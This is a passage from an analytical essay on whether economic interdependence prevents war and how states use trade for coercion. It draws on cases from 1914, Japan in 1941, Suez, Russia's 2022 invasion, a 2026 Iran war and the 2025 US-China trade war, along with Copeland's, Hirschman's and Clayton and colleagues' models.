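| No militarized action | 247 | 21% |

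Even "use of force" covers minor incidents. Peru's navy several times seized American fishing boats in waters that Peru claimed, and the dispute records list these seizures as uses of force, one step below war. Trade may well discourage such seizures without discouraging a government that hopes to rule a continent.

The data often leave out the larger wars. Oneal and Russett dropped all but the first year of each world war, partly because the trade records are so incomplete. This excludes Germany's invasions of France and the Soviet Union and Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor. An earlier study, *The Kantian Peace* (Oneal and Russett 1999), lacked trade or output figures for most of the country pairs that fought in Korea and Vietnam, and for most Arab–Israeli pairs. Oneal and Russett expected these gaps to make trade look less beneficial than it is, because most of the missing pairs were enemies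 that did not trade. Even so, the gaps leave very little evidence about large wars.

The dispute data also cover only conflicts between recognised states, and exclude colonial wars and covert operations. A sample that begins in 1885 therefore omits most of the European conquest of Africa, even though it took place during the sample period. The data exclude coups as well, so they provide no evidence about a small group seizing power within its own country.

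No state has attempted to conquer the world since 1945, but this does not show that trade prevented it. Suppose the chance of such an attempt would have been 1 per cent a year without trade, and that trade halved it. The chance of 50 years with no attempt would then be 61 per cent without trade and 78 per cent with it. Since no attempt is the most likely outcome in both cases, its absence is very weak evidence about whether trade is a strong restraint or none at all.

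The studies are more useful for judging a conqueror who takes one neighbour at a time, since the early steps would resemble the local conflicts in the data. If a doubling of trade cut the risk of each attack by 30 per cent, as Feng and colleagues estimate, a government that would otherwise have attacked ten neighbours would still attack about seven. By then it might control enough territory and industry to need the remaining three much less.

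## Why states that depended on trade have still gone to war

The statistical studies leave out most large wars, so the best evidence about those wars comes from individual cases. Trade has failed to prevent war in three ways. Some governments knew roughly how much a war would harm them and accepted it. Others misjudged the harm, or how likely they were to suffer it. Still others fought because they depended on imports they expected to lose.

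### Copeland's theory of trade expectations

Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade restrains a government only if it expects the trade to continue. A state that expects its suppliers to cut it off has a reason to seize supplies while it still can. Oneal and Russett tested the first part of this theory.

In an exchange with three reviewers, published by McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), Copeland shows how he measures a country's dependence on trade. Two countries each produce 100 without trade. Trade raises one country's output to 110, but if its partner later cuts it off, output falls to 85, because the country has specialised and must now adjust. Copeland adds the gain of 10 to the fall of 15 below the starting point, so the country's dependence is 25. Its partner gains 7 from trade and would fall to 95 if cut off, so the partner's dependence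 is 12. Copeland complains that liberal writers count only the gain, while realists, who think states mainly seek power and security, count only the fall below the starting point.

Suppose the more dependent country could attack a neighbour to get a supply of its own. If the attack succeeds, the country has 105 after the costs of fighting, and if it fails, 70. With a 60 per cent chance of success, war is worth 0.6 × 105 + 0.4 × 70 = 91. If *p* is the probability that trade will continue, peace is worth 85 + 25*p*. The country therefore expects to do better by fighting if it thinks *p* is below 0.24.

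| | Value of peace | Value of war | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country that has never traded | 100 | 91 | Peace |
| Dependent country, 90% sure that trade will continue | 107.5 | 91 | Peace |
| Dependent country, 90% sure of a cut-off | 87.5 | 91 | War |
| Its less dependent partner, 90% sure of a cut-off | 96.2 | 91 | Peace |

Trade makes a dependent country more peaceful than if it had never traded while it trusts its supplier, but more dangerous once it loses that trust. The less dependent partner would choose peace even if it were certain to lose the trade, so Copeland expects the more dependent state to start the war.

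A government in this position may also have little time. If its stocks are running down and its chance of success will drop to 40 per cent within a year, war will then be worth only 84, less than the 85 the government would have without trade, so it must fight now or accept the decline.

Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objected that a country can stop specialising after a cut-off and get back to 100. Copeland replied that great powers worry about their relative position, so getting back to 100 over five years would not reassure one much if its neighbours had meanwhile grown to 115, 120 and 130. The supplier could not easily remove the danger by promising to keep selling, because of the commitment problem Fearon described.

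Copeland examined 40 periods of great-power crisis and war between 1790 and 1991, and reported support for his theory in 86.7 per cent of cases. No whole number of cases out of 40 gives that percentage, though 26 out of 30 does, so he must have left some periods out. Benjamin Fordham, the most critical reviewer, pointed out that the sample contains only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. It omits long periods of peace between heavy traders, such as relations between Britain and the United States after their quarrel over Venezuela in 1895–96. Fordham also thought that Copeland had improved the standard opportunity-cost argument rather than replaced it, because that argument had always treated future trade as what a government gives up by fighting. The arithmetic above supports him, because it compares the value of peace with the value of war in the usual way.

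Copeland assumes that leaders care only about their country's security, not their own wealth or survival in office. His theory therefore covers a state that fights because it fears decline, but not a ruler who wants power for himself.

### Europe in 1914

Europe's great powers traded heavily with one another before the First World War, but Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, point out that the war began between countries that did not trade heavily with each other. The table gives some of their figures for each country's trade with the other in 1913, as a share of its total trade.

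| Countries | Share of the first country's trade | Share of the second country's trade |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Russia | 13.5% | 45.5% |
| Germany and Austria-Hungary | 9.3% | 37.0% |
| Britain and Germany | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| France and Germany | 11.7% | 7.0% |
| Austria-Hungary and Russia | 4.2% | 3.5% |

No comparable figure exists for Austria-Hungary and Serbia, whose conflict started the war. In 1906 Austria-Hungary stopped importing Serbian livestock in a dispute nicknamed the Pig War. Serbia found other customers, so by 1914 the two countries had little trade to lose by fighting each other.

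Gartzke and Lupu measure dependence by shares of total trade because output figures are missing for much of eastern Europe. Gartzke and Li had shown earlier that such shares exaggerate the dependence of countries that trade little, but the western powers were not among those countries. Germany's trade came to about 38 per cent of its output, and about a third of that trade was with Britain, France and Russia. When Germany went to war with all three, it put at risk trade worth roughly 12 per cent of its output.

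Between 1871 and 1913, countries with close economic ties usually settled their crises peacefully. Britain gave way to France over Siam in 1893, and France gave way to Britain at Fashoda, on the upper Nile, in 1898. Britain did not retaliate when Russian warships fired on its fishing boats in 1904, and Germany backed down twice over Morocco. In the Balkans, where countries traded little with one another, similar quarrels repeatedly led to war. The theory that trade discourages war predicts this pattern, but there are few cases, and the collapse of the Ottoman Empire gave the Balkan states more territory to fight over. Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that they cannot prove that trade restrained the western powers.

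Gartzke and Lupu argue that alliances overrode the restraint of economic interdependence in July 1914. In earlier crises Russia had failed to support Serbia, and Germany had failed to support Austria-Hungary. To make their promises believable, both great powers tied themselves more closely to these allies, which had less trade to lose. Each then expected the other to back down again, partly because both had so much to lose from a general war. The German foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, thought that firm support for Austria-Hungary would keep Russia quiet, while Russian officials thought that firmness would make Germany and Austria-Hungary relent. In this account, governments misjudged the chance of war partly because economic ties made them overconfident. Gartzke and Lupu conclude that Europe might have avoided the war if its eastern half had been as integrated as its western half.

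Trade levels explain how the First World War started better than why it spread. Germany and Russia traded more with each other than any other pair in the data, yet they were the two governments that turned a Balkan war into a European one.

A rival explanation is that German leaders wanted to fight Russia before its army and railways became too strong. On this view, they accepted losing trade to avoid a worse position later. Patrick McDonald and Kevin Sweeney documented rising tariffs between Germany and Russia, which also gave both governments some reason for the pessimism about trade that Copeland's theory requires. Gartzke and Lupu see such tariffs as closely tied to the hostility that led to war, so they doubt that they can count as a separate cause.

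Governments may also expect a war to interrupt only part of their trade with the enemy. Grinberg argues in *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* that the most interdependent countries have the strongest incentives to keep trading during a war. If leaders anticipate this, the prospect of losing trade is the weakest deterrent between countries that trade the most.

### How the threat of sanctions encouraged conquest

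The Allied blockade of Germany and Austria-Hungary during the First World War killed between 300,000 and 400,000 civilians, according to a book review published by the CIA. The victors hoped that fear of another blockade would prevent future wars, and the League of Nations made economic sanctions its main weapon against aggressors. In *The Economic Weapon* (2022), the historian Nicholas Mulder argues that Germany, Italy and Japan took the threat seriously but responded by trying to become self-sufficient. They lacked essential raw materials at home, so they also looked for territory that could supply them.

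The League imposed sanctions on Italy in November 1935, about a month after Italy invaded Ethiopia. It considered an oil embargo but never adopted one, and Italy won the war. In the ChinaTalk interview *How the Drive for Autarchy Caused WWII*, Mulder says that Germany's defence planners met in December 1935 to discuss what was happening to Italy and decided that Germany needed "raw materials freedom", meaning an economy that could fight without imports. The Four Year Plan followed in 1936 under Hermann Göring. It aimed to make Germany independent of foreign fuel within eighteen months and ready for a war of conquest within four years.

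The planners had good reason to worry, because the Great Depression had made oil, ore and scrap metal so cheap that Germany and Japan were importing large amounts of them for rearmament even as world trade collapsed. The chemical company IG Farben offered a partial solution, a process that turned coal into liquid fuel under heat and high pressure but needed enormous amounts of coal and energy. Japan built coal-to-fuel plants in Korea and Manchuria, but they could not produce all the oil it needed. A government that insisted on complete self-sufficiency would have to get the rest by conquest.

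The threat of sanctions deters aggression only if the target believes that it will keep its trade by staying at peace. A government that expects a confrontation anyway will conclude that its imports are unreliable. In terms of the earlier example, it lowers its estimate of *p*, which makes seizing supplies more attractive.

Mulder has stronger evidence that fear of a blockade shaped these governments' preparations and timing than that they would have kept the peace without that fear. Hitler had called for conquering land in eastern Europe a decade before the sanctions on Italy, and Mulder himself thinks war with Nazi Germany was probably inevitable at some point. He is much less certain that Italy and Japan had to end up on Germany's side.

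### Japan and the oil embargo of 1941

In 1941 Japan got about four fifths of its oil from the United States and produced almost none of its own. It had been fighting in China since 1937 and needed American oil and metal to continue. After war broke out in Europe, the British Empire kept more of its raw materials for itself, so Japan came to depend even more on American suppliers.

The United States reduced those supplies in stages. In 1938 President Roosevelt asked American companies to restrict some sales. In 1940 he let a commercial treaty with Japan lapse and limited exports of scrap metal and iron ore. In July 1941, as Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, he froze Japan's assets in the United States. According to Mulder, officials including Dean Acheson then tightened the restrictions on their own initiative while Roosevelt was away meeting Churchill, and oil shipments stopped.

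Britain and the Dutch East Indies joined the embargo. The Dutch colony was the only large producer within reach of Japan, which had earlier been negotiating for as much as 60 per cent of its oil. Mulder thinks those talks failed partly because Japan demanded too much. By the autumn, Japan could reach an agreement with Washington, let its stocks run down, or take the oil by force. Japan's leaders tried three rounds of diplomacy and committed to war only in late November. They attacked Pearl Harbor to stop the American fleet from interfering while their forces seized the oilfields and other resources of Southeast Asia.

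Japan under embargo is the clearest case of a state whose dependence on trade gave it a motive for war. Copeland thinks Japan might eventually have recovered from the embargo in absolute terms, but would have fallen behind the oil-rich United States and Soviet Union. The events leading to war resemble what he calls a trade-security spiral, in which a state's efforts to secure its supplies alarm its trading partner, which then restricts trade further.

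But Japan could probably have recovered its oil by withdrawing from China, as Washington demanded. Its leaders refused because they wanted to keep their conquests and their standing as a great power. Fordham notes that many of them expected to lose the war. In the earlier example, an attack with a 30 per cent chance of success would be worth 80.5, less than the 85 a country could expect after a cut-off. Leaders who accepted such odds must have thought giving way would be far worse than its economic cost alone.

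Fordham suggests looking at how Japan's leaders in 1941 had reached office. Assassinations and other pressures had removed more cautious men from Japanese politics, so the group that chose war was unusually uncompromising. A different group facing the same embargo might have chosen to withdraw.

Shea objects that, on Copeland's own evidence, Japan would have gone to war even if the oil had kept flowing, because it would have used American oil to attack the Soviet Union. Copeland agrees that Japan was bound to attack someone. He argues that Roosevelt kept the embargo in place to protect the Soviet Union, knowing this would push Japan south. Mulder doubts that Japan would have turned north without American sanctions, because the oil it needed was in the Dutch East Indies. If Copeland is right, the embargo had more effect on which country Japan attacked than on whether it went to war.

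### Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the gas that the European Union imported in 2021. Russia also depended on Europe, which bought roughly three quarters of its gas exports and half of its crude oil exports. Oil and gas provided nearly half of the Russian government's revenue. German governments had defended this trade for decades, partly by arguing that it gave Moscow a stake in peace.

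Russia's leaders had prepared for some economic losses. After Western governments imposed sanctions over the seizure of Crimea in 2014, Russia paid down foreign debt and built up more than $600 billion in reserves. But it left about half of that money where Western governments could reach it, and they froze around $300 billion within days of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Russia would have moved the money if it had expected this. The invasion plan also depended on taking Kyiv within days, before Europe had time to organise a response. President Putin and his advisers seem to have accepted some losses but underestimated how large they would be.

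Russia's leaders had some reason to expect a mild European response to their 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The sanctions of 2014 had left the energy trade largely intact, and European companies later helped finance Nord Stream 2, a second gas pipeline from Russia to Germany. Europe's dependence on Russian gas, which was supposed to restrain Russia, may have convinced Putin that European governments would not dare punish him severely.

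Russian output fell by 1 or 2 per cent in 2022, much less than the fall of around 10 per cent that early forecasts had predicted. Energy prices rose sharply, and Russia sold the oil that Europe no longer wanted to India and China at a discount. These sales reduced the harm from losing European trade, as Martin and colleagues' model describes. Gas was harder to redirect because most of Russia's pipelines ran west. Russia also cut most of its pipeline deliveries to the European Union during 2022 to put pressure on member governments.

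Copeland's theory fits Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine poorly. The Nord Stream 2 pipeline had been complete since September 2021 and needed only regulatory approval, so Russia had good prospects of selling more gas to Germany if it stayed at peace. The theory fits the beginning of the conflict better. In 2013 Ukraine was about to sign a trade agreement with the European Union that would have kept it out of a Russian-led customs union.

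Political motives explain more of Russia's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022 than economic ones do. Putin had argued in a July 2021 essay that Russians and Ukrainians were one people, and he regarded Ukraine's growing ties with NATO as a threat. He did not have to persuade voters or an independent parliament that these aims were worth the money.

### The Iran war of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against ships in the Strait of Hormuz, and the number of vessels passing through fell by 70 per cent, according to Ferragamo's *The Strait of Hormuz*. Iran later laid mines, and the United States blockaded Iranian shipping.

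Almost 21 million barrels of oil a day crossed the Strait of Hormuz in the first half of 2025. The average fell to 4.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Oil disruptions from Iran war to continue through next year, US says* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Middle Eastern producers who could not export their oil had to shut down wells, which took 5.5 million barrels a day out of production in July. One energy consultancy estimated that the disruption was three times as large as the one caused by the 1973 Arab oil embargo.

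Trade between the United States and Iran, the two main belligerents, could not have prevented this war, because decades of American sanctions had left almost none. Any economic restraint on Washington had to come through the world oil market. But the United States exports more petroleum than it imports, and the worst shortages and blackouts were in Asian countries that had no say in the decision to attack. Washington could have foreseen the disruption, since Iran had threatened in 2019 to close the Strait of Hormuz, but may have misjudged how long it would last. Iran's nuclear programme and its support for armed groups in the region explain the war more directly than trade does.

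Closing the strait also harmed Iran, which ships most of its own oil through it. After the attack, however, the government was fighting for its survival, and controlling the strait was one of the few ways it could hurt a much stronger enemy. Other countries' dependence on the strait had also made it worth fighting over. Iran threatened to charge passing ships a fee, and President Trump announced a 20 per cent toll of his own on their cargo.

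A ceasefire in June lasted less than a month. On 15 July, 11 ships crossed the Strait of Hormuz, down from a daily average of 125 before the war, according to MarineLink's *US-Iran Attacks Escalation Chokes Hormuz Shipping* (2026). *Brent settles at over $100 a barrel as Middle East conflict intensifies* (Somasekhar and Mukherjee, 2026) reported that Brent crude, the main international oil benchmark, closed above $100 a barrel on 9 September after the heaviest attacks on shipping of the war so far.

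These losses pushed the two sides to negotiate. MarineLink's *US, Iran Explore Phased Deal to Reopen Hormuz, End Blockade* (2026) describes talks in late September on a plan for Iran to reopen the strait and the United States to lift its blockade. Iranian officials recognised how much Iran would lose in a long confrontation, but the commitment problem kept the two governments from settling because neither wanted to give up its leverage first.

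The rest of the world also adapted. By early December, tankers under American escort and pipelines bypassing the strait were carrying substantial amounts of oil, according to the Associated Press's *Oil is still flowing from the Mideast* (2026). This softened the shock to the world economy but also reduced the economic pressure on Washington to end the conflict.

### When economic costs did restrain governments

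The Agadir crisis of 1911 is a likely case of economic ties preventing a war. Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco to challenge French control there. French lenders then withdrew short-term loans from Berlin, the stock exchange fell sharply, and German financiers pressed for a settlement. Germany backed down. The historian L. C. F. Turner, whom Gartzke and Lupu cite, gives two other reasons for the retreat. The German navy was too weak to face France if Britain supported it, and neither Austria-Hungary nor Russia had much interest in Morocco. Financial losses thus helped restrain Germany in a dispute it could lose without serious harm.

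Sanctions also had some successes between the wars. Threats from the League persuaded Yugoslavia in 1921 and Greece in 1925 to abandon attacks on their neighbours. Mulder told the Hoover Institution that in 1940 Britain and the United States used Spain's need for oil to help keep its dictator, Francisco Franco, from joining the Axis. Hitler's reluctance to promise Franco the French colonies he wanted probably mattered too.

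Tocqueville 21's *Economic Sanctions and the Backlash to Liberal Internationalism* points out that all of these were relatively weak regional powers, and that sanctions failed against Germany, Italy and Japan. The sanctioning countries' demands also differed. Franco could keep his oil supply by staying out of a war, whereas Japan would have had to abandon one it had been fighting for four years. Mulder thinks the success with Spain made Washington too confident about using an oil embargo against Japan the following year.

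In the Suez crisis of 1956, economic pressure stopped a stronger country after it had attacked. In July, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal, which carried about two thirds of Western Europe's oil. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, feared that Nasser could cut off Britain's oil, so dependence helped motivate the war, much as Copeland's theory predicts. Britain and France secretly agreed with Israel that it would invade Egypt and give them a pretext to intervene. Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French troops landed a week later.

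Eden had expected the United States to tolerate the operation, but Washington blocked Britain's access to loans from the International Monetary Fund and withheld emergency oil supplies. Egypt had responded to the attack by sinking ships to close the canal, which cut off the oil route the attack was meant to protect. Investors sold sterling, and Britain lost about $280 million of its reserves in November, more than a tenth of the total.

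The British cabinet agreed to a ceasefire on 6 November, one day after the first troops landed. Harold Macmillan, the chancellor of the exchequer, had told his colleagues that Britain had lost £100 million in a week, though the true figure was about £32 million. Soviet threats, opposition at the United Nations and protests at home also influenced the decision. After Britain committed to withdrawing its troops, the United States supported a $1.3 billion IMF package.

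The pressure worked quickly because Britain could end it by leaving a country it did not need to conquer to survive, and because it could trust the United States, its ally, to restore its credit afterwards. France was less exposed because it had arranged its own IMF credit before the invasion. Its government wanted to keep fighting and stopped only because it could not go on without Britain.

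## How states use trade to dominate others without conquest

At Suez, the United States used economic pressure to change British policy. Governments can use the same kind of pressure in peacetime to change a weaker partner's alliances, laws or choice of suppliers. A state that did this to enough countries could dominate them while everyone kept trading.

### Why the smaller partner gives way

Albert Hirschman, an economist who had fled Nazi Germany, explained how trade gives one state power over another in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). Any government can stop its country's trade with another. If losing that trade would hurt the other country badly enough, that country's government will make concessions to keep it.

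Suppose a large country produces goods worth 1,500 a year, a small one produces goods worth 100, and the two exchange goods worth 30. That trade equals 2 per cent of the large country's output and 30 per cent of the small one's. If it stopped, each could replace part of it with other customers and suppliers. The large country could replace nearly all of it and would lose 3 a year. The small one would lose 10, because it has planted its fields for a market it cannot find elsewhere.

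The small country would lose 10 a year if the trade stopped, so it does better to accept any demand that costs it less than that. The large country would lose 3 a year, so it would accept a demand of at most 3. It can also carry out a threat more easily, since stopping the trade would cost it 0.2 per cent of its output and the small country 10 per cent. If the large country demanded 6 a year and the small country held out for a year before giving in, the large country would recover its losses within six months.

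If a small country gains 10 from trade with a larger one and concedes 6 to keep it, it is still 4 better off than it would be without the trade. Its government therefore has a reason to maintain the relationship even though it has to take orders from the larger country.

Hirschman thought a large state could deliberately make its trading partners more dependent on it than it was on them. It could trade with small, poor countries rather than rich ones, buy crops that had few other customers, and pay more than the world price so that farmers grew more of them. Those farmers and the merchants who shipped their crops would then press their government to stay on good terms with the buyer.

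### Germany and south-eastern Europe in the 1930s

Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany. It was short of gold and foreign currency, so it made clearing agreements, under which a country that sold goods to Germany could spend the proceeds only on German goods. In 1938 Germany took 59 per cent of Bulgaria's exports and supplied 52 per cent of its imports, but Bulgaria accounted for little more than 1 per cent of Germany's trade.

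These figures show that Germany had leverage, but not how much it gained from it. Ritschl (2001), in *Nazi economic imperialism and the exploitation of the small*, used archival records of Germany's foreign exchange balances for 1938–40 and found that trade policy alone had only a small effect. The region depended on Germany partly because its trade with the Soviet Union had collapsed, and the regional pattern of trade looked much as it did in 1913. Exploitation generally began with military occupation and was massive from then on.

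Exchange balances don't measure political influence, which interested Hirschman at least as much as profit. The evidence that trade gave Germany influence is also mixed. Bulgaria and Yugoslavia both sold a large share of their exports to Germany, and both joined the Axis in March 1941. But when Bulgaria joined, German troops were already waiting across the Danube in Romania. Yugoslav officers overthrew their government two days after it signed the pact, and Germany had to invade.

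Bulgaria preferred the clearing system, so Germany did not simply impose it. Asenova (2012) attributes this preference to the structure of Bulgaria's economy and to the benefits its political and economic elites expected. The system also survived the end of German power in the region.

In a 1978 essay, Hirschman added a point he thought he had left out of his earlier work. A small country pays close attention to a relationship that governs its whole economy, while the large country has many other concerns. The small country may therefore work harder to escape than the large one does to keep control.

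### Watching and cutting off a network

Hirschman's theory deals mostly with pairs of countries. Modern trade also runs through shared networks for payments, data and parts. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that these networks concentrate power in a few places. A bank that joins a payment system wants the one that most other banks already use. The largest system therefore attracts most newcomers and becomes a hub that carries nearly all the traffic.

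A government with legal authority over a hub can read the traffic passing through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can see every cell. It can also shut an opponent out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Interdependence becomes weaponized when governments use hubs in these ways.

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury obtained its records to trace terrorist money. In 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under European sanctions, with strong American encouragement. When the United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, it threatened to penalize foreign companies for business with Iran that their own governments allowed. The French finance minister complained that the United States was not the "economic policeman of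 the planet". Most large European companies left Iran anyway, and SWIFT suspended some Iranian banks again that November.

A government can do little with a hub unless it has the laws and agencies to exploit it. Farrell and Newman compare SWIFT with the internet, much of whose traffic passes through American companies. The United States could make those companies hand over information, so it could monitor the internet even without its allies' consent. But it could not use the internet as a chokepoint, because no domestic institution had the power to make the companies cut other countries off.

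This account contradicts an older liberal one. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who developed the theory of complex interdependence, thought that global networks have several possible hubs and leave countries vulnerable to one another. They expected imbalances to shrink as new connections filled gaps in the networks. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a world can have several hubs while most countries control none. A government that controls a hub can respond to a threat with a similar one, while the others have to comply or find a route around the hub being used against them.

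### How a dominant state joins its threats together

A large country seldom has to rely on a single product for leverage. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a dominant state that can make many suppliers act together, so that a foreign company or government that breaks an agreement with one supplier loses access to all of them.

In the model, a company receives goods before it pays for them, and courts cannot always make it pay. It pays because a supplier it cheated would never deal with it again. Suppose a company buys chips from one supplier and software from another. Its future business is worth 100 if it keeps both suppliers, 70 if it keeps only one, and nothing if it loses both. If it cheats the chip supplier, it loses 100 − 70 = 30 of future business, so that supplier can safely extend up to 30 in credit. The software supplier can do the same,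 so the company can get up to 60 in total.

Now suppose that both will leave if the company cheats either of them. Cheating would cost it the full 100, so they can safely give it credit of up to 100 between them. In symbols, if *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the gains from cheating each supplier and *v* is the value of future business, the conditions change as follows:

- With separate threats, *g*₁ ≤ *v*(both) − *v*(second only), *g*₂ ≤ *v*(both) − *v*(first only), and *g*₁ + *g*₂ ≤ *v*(both).
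- With a joint threat, only *g*₁ + *g*₂ ≤ *v*(both) remains.

The joint threat makes the company more trustworthy and lets it do more business. The dominant state can then demand a payment or political favour worth up to the company's extra profit, and the company will still agree. If the company needed both inputs to operate, each supplier could already threaten it with the loss of everything, and joining the threats would add nothing.

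The dominant state can also threaten to cut off any company that refuses its terms. The company must then weigh what it would lose by complying against everything it would lose without access to the network. American sanctions on Iran gave European banks this choice.

A dominant state chooses its demands partly for their effects on other countries and companies. The United States pressed European governments and companies to stop using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Such equipment is more useful when others use it too, so each customer that dropped Huawei made it less attractive in countries Washington could not pressure. A company deciding whether to comply considers only its own losses, while the dominant state gains from the change in the whole market. Maggiori (2026) applies the same reasoning to ASML, which relies on American suppliers. Washington can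 threaten to extend its export controls to foreign products made with American technology unless ASML stops certain sales to China.

Another of Clayton and colleagues' examples, China's Belt and Road lending, fits events less well. They describe the lending as a joint threat, because a government that defaults on a Chinese loan also risks its trade with China. That should let the government borrow more and let Beijing ask for political favours in return. But Setser notes in *Weaponizing Interdependence*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China's leverage over Zambia fell when Zambia defaulted on loans from Chinese state banks. Ecuador took a great deal of Chinese money for dams but did not stay closely aligned with China.

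The basic model also has only one dominant state, and every state in it knows how much harm the others can bear. No state refuses a demand it should have accepted, so the dominant state never has to carry out a threat. But two large powers that misjudge each other's endurance may have to inflict damage before they learn how much each can bear.

### Why targets look for other suppliers

A government that expects such demands has a reason to build alternatives before they come. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger show that the dominant state's power rises steeply as its control of a supply approaches 100 per cent. If it withholds a share ω of a country's foreign supply of some input, the price of the country's foreign supply is multiplied by

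(1 / (1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1))

where σ again measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. The economists use a σ of 6 for goods and 1.78 for financial services, which gives these results:

| Share of foreign supply withheld | Price of foreign goods multiplied by | Price of foreign financial services multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.5 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 47 |

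A country that cuts the share of its foreign financial business within the dominant state's reach from 95 to 85 per cent removes about three quarters of the price increase it had to fear. Cutting the share by another ten points would help much less. Governments can therefore gain a good deal of security by diversifying their suppliers of a few nearly monopolised inputs, without giving up trade in general.

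In 2010, China held back rare earths from Japan during a dispute over a fishing boat. These metals are used in strong magnets, among other things. Japan responded by helping to finance Lynas, an Australian producer, and over the following decade reduced its dependence on China for rare earths from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent.

Many governments may go much further to guard against coercion. In the simplest version of Clayton and colleagues' model, each country restricts the dominant state's payment system completely and subsidises its own, so the world loses the benefit of a common system. Every country would have been better off had there been no threat of coercion. Each government that leaves a shared system makes it less useful to those who remain, but doesn't take that harm into account.

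The dominant state loses too, since it has less to threaten with. It can do better by committing to limit its demands, for example through an international organisation. In the earlier example, if the large country took the small one's whole gain of 10, the small one would have no reason to stay, but a credible promise to take only 5 might keep it for decades. Clayton and colleagues therefore describe the liberal trading order as a form of American statecraft rather than an absence of it.

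They also estimate how much various countries would have lost in 2019 if the United States or China had cut them off. The largest losses an American-led coalition could inflict were several times the largest a Chinese-led one could. Much of the American power came from finance, because the coalition often controlled more than 80 or 90 per cent of the financial services a country bought from abroad. Nearly all of China's power came from manufacturing.

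These estimates are a poor guide to a sudden crisis. They assume that companies have had time to find substitutes, and they put all goods and non-financial services into one category, which hides China's control of particular minerals. Setser is more sceptical of finance as a weapon, because the financial sanctions of 2022 did not stop Russia from fighting while it could still sell its oil.

### The contest between the United States and China

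In the trade war of 2025, the United States and China tested their leverage over each other, and each could do the other serious harm. Their trade in goods in 2024 was worth about 2 per cent of American output and 3 per cent of Chinese output, so neither depended on the other as heavily as Bulgaria had depended on Germany.

| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| February–March 2025 | Puts new tariffs of 20% on all Chinese goods | Puts tariffs on some American goods and requires export licences for five metals |
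| April 2025 | Raises the new tariffs to 145% and requires licences for Nvidia's H20 AI chip | Raises its tariffs to 125% and requires licences for seven rare earths and magnets made from them |
| 12 May, Geneva | Cuts its new tariffs to 30% for 90 days | Cuts its April tariffs to 10% and promises to suspend other countermeasures |
| Late May | Restricts sales of chip-design software and aircraft-engine parts | Issues rare-earth licences slowly |
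| June, London | Agrees to lift the new restrictions | Agrees to speed up the licences |
| 29 September | Extends its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it | |
| 9–10 October | Threatens a further tariff of 100% | Announces licensing for foreign products that contain even traces of Chinese rare earths |
| 30 October, Busan | Cuts its new tariffs to 20% and suspends the ownership rule for a year | Suspends the October controls for a year and agrees to buy American soybeans again |

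China's greatest leverage came from rare earths, even though they were one of the smallest items in its trade with the United States. American imports of rare-earth metals and compounds from all countries were worth only about $170 million in 2024. But according to Richards and Hanacek in *Elemental Leverage*, China accounts for about 70 per cent of rare-earth mining, about 90 per cent of processing, and over 90 per cent of high-performance magnet manufacturing. In May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago plant for a week because it could not get enough magnets.

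Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, explains why withholding such a cheap input can do so much damage. Rare earths make up a tiny share of the cost of a car or a chip, so even a large price increase hardly matters to manufacturers, but they have to stop production if they cannot get any. An export licence, unlike a tariff, lets a government choose which foreign factories get the material and when.

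China also stopped buying American farm goods and counted on farming states to press Washington for a settlement. It did not try to sell off its American government bonds. Setser takes this as further evidence that financial holdings are hard to turn into leverage.

The United States and China each made concessions. The United States abandoned tariffs that would have stopped most trade, and suspended an export rule that would have covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. In July it had already decided to let Nvidia sell the H20 chip in China again, and in December President Trump agreed to allow sales of the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. China suspended its broadest rare-earth controls but kept the licensing system of April 2025, so it could slow deliveries again. It also accepted US tariffs well above those of a year earlier.

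Setser thinks the precedent of a successful Chinese response matters more than the tariffs. The European Union, whose economy is about as large as China's, made a much worse deal at Turnberry in Scotland in July 2025. It accepted higher American tariffs, did not retaliate, and reduced some of its own tariffs. European officials say they gave way because they depended on the United States for security, not because they depended on its market. By their account, the United States succeeded because it could combine a trade threat with an implied threat to Europe's security, while China had no American protection to lose.

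In February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them, and the administration turned to other laws. The US-China truce was due to last until 10 November 2026, so its terms still applied when Trump and Xi Jinping held their summit in May.

Mutual vulnerability restrained both governments, but only after each had tested the other. The highest tariffs lasted about a month, and the worst threats of October led to a settlement within three weeks. Falling American share and bond prices in April probably also contributed to the first retreat. But the same vulnerability had let each side threaten the other, and each truce left both able to do so again. The episode is also weak evidence about whether interdependence restrains war, because neither government was deciding whether to fight, and what each was asked to give up was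 small compared with Taiwan.

### China's drive for self-reliance

The truce gave both governments time to reduce the dependence that had made them agree to it. China had started doing so long before. Its *Made in China 2025* plan, published in 2015, set targets for replacing foreign suppliers in advanced industries, and that same year China opened its own system for international payments in yuan. In 2024 it put 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, into the third round of a state fund for the chip industry. Setser points out that China can pay for this from its own savings, so foreign governments cannot stop it by refusing to lend.

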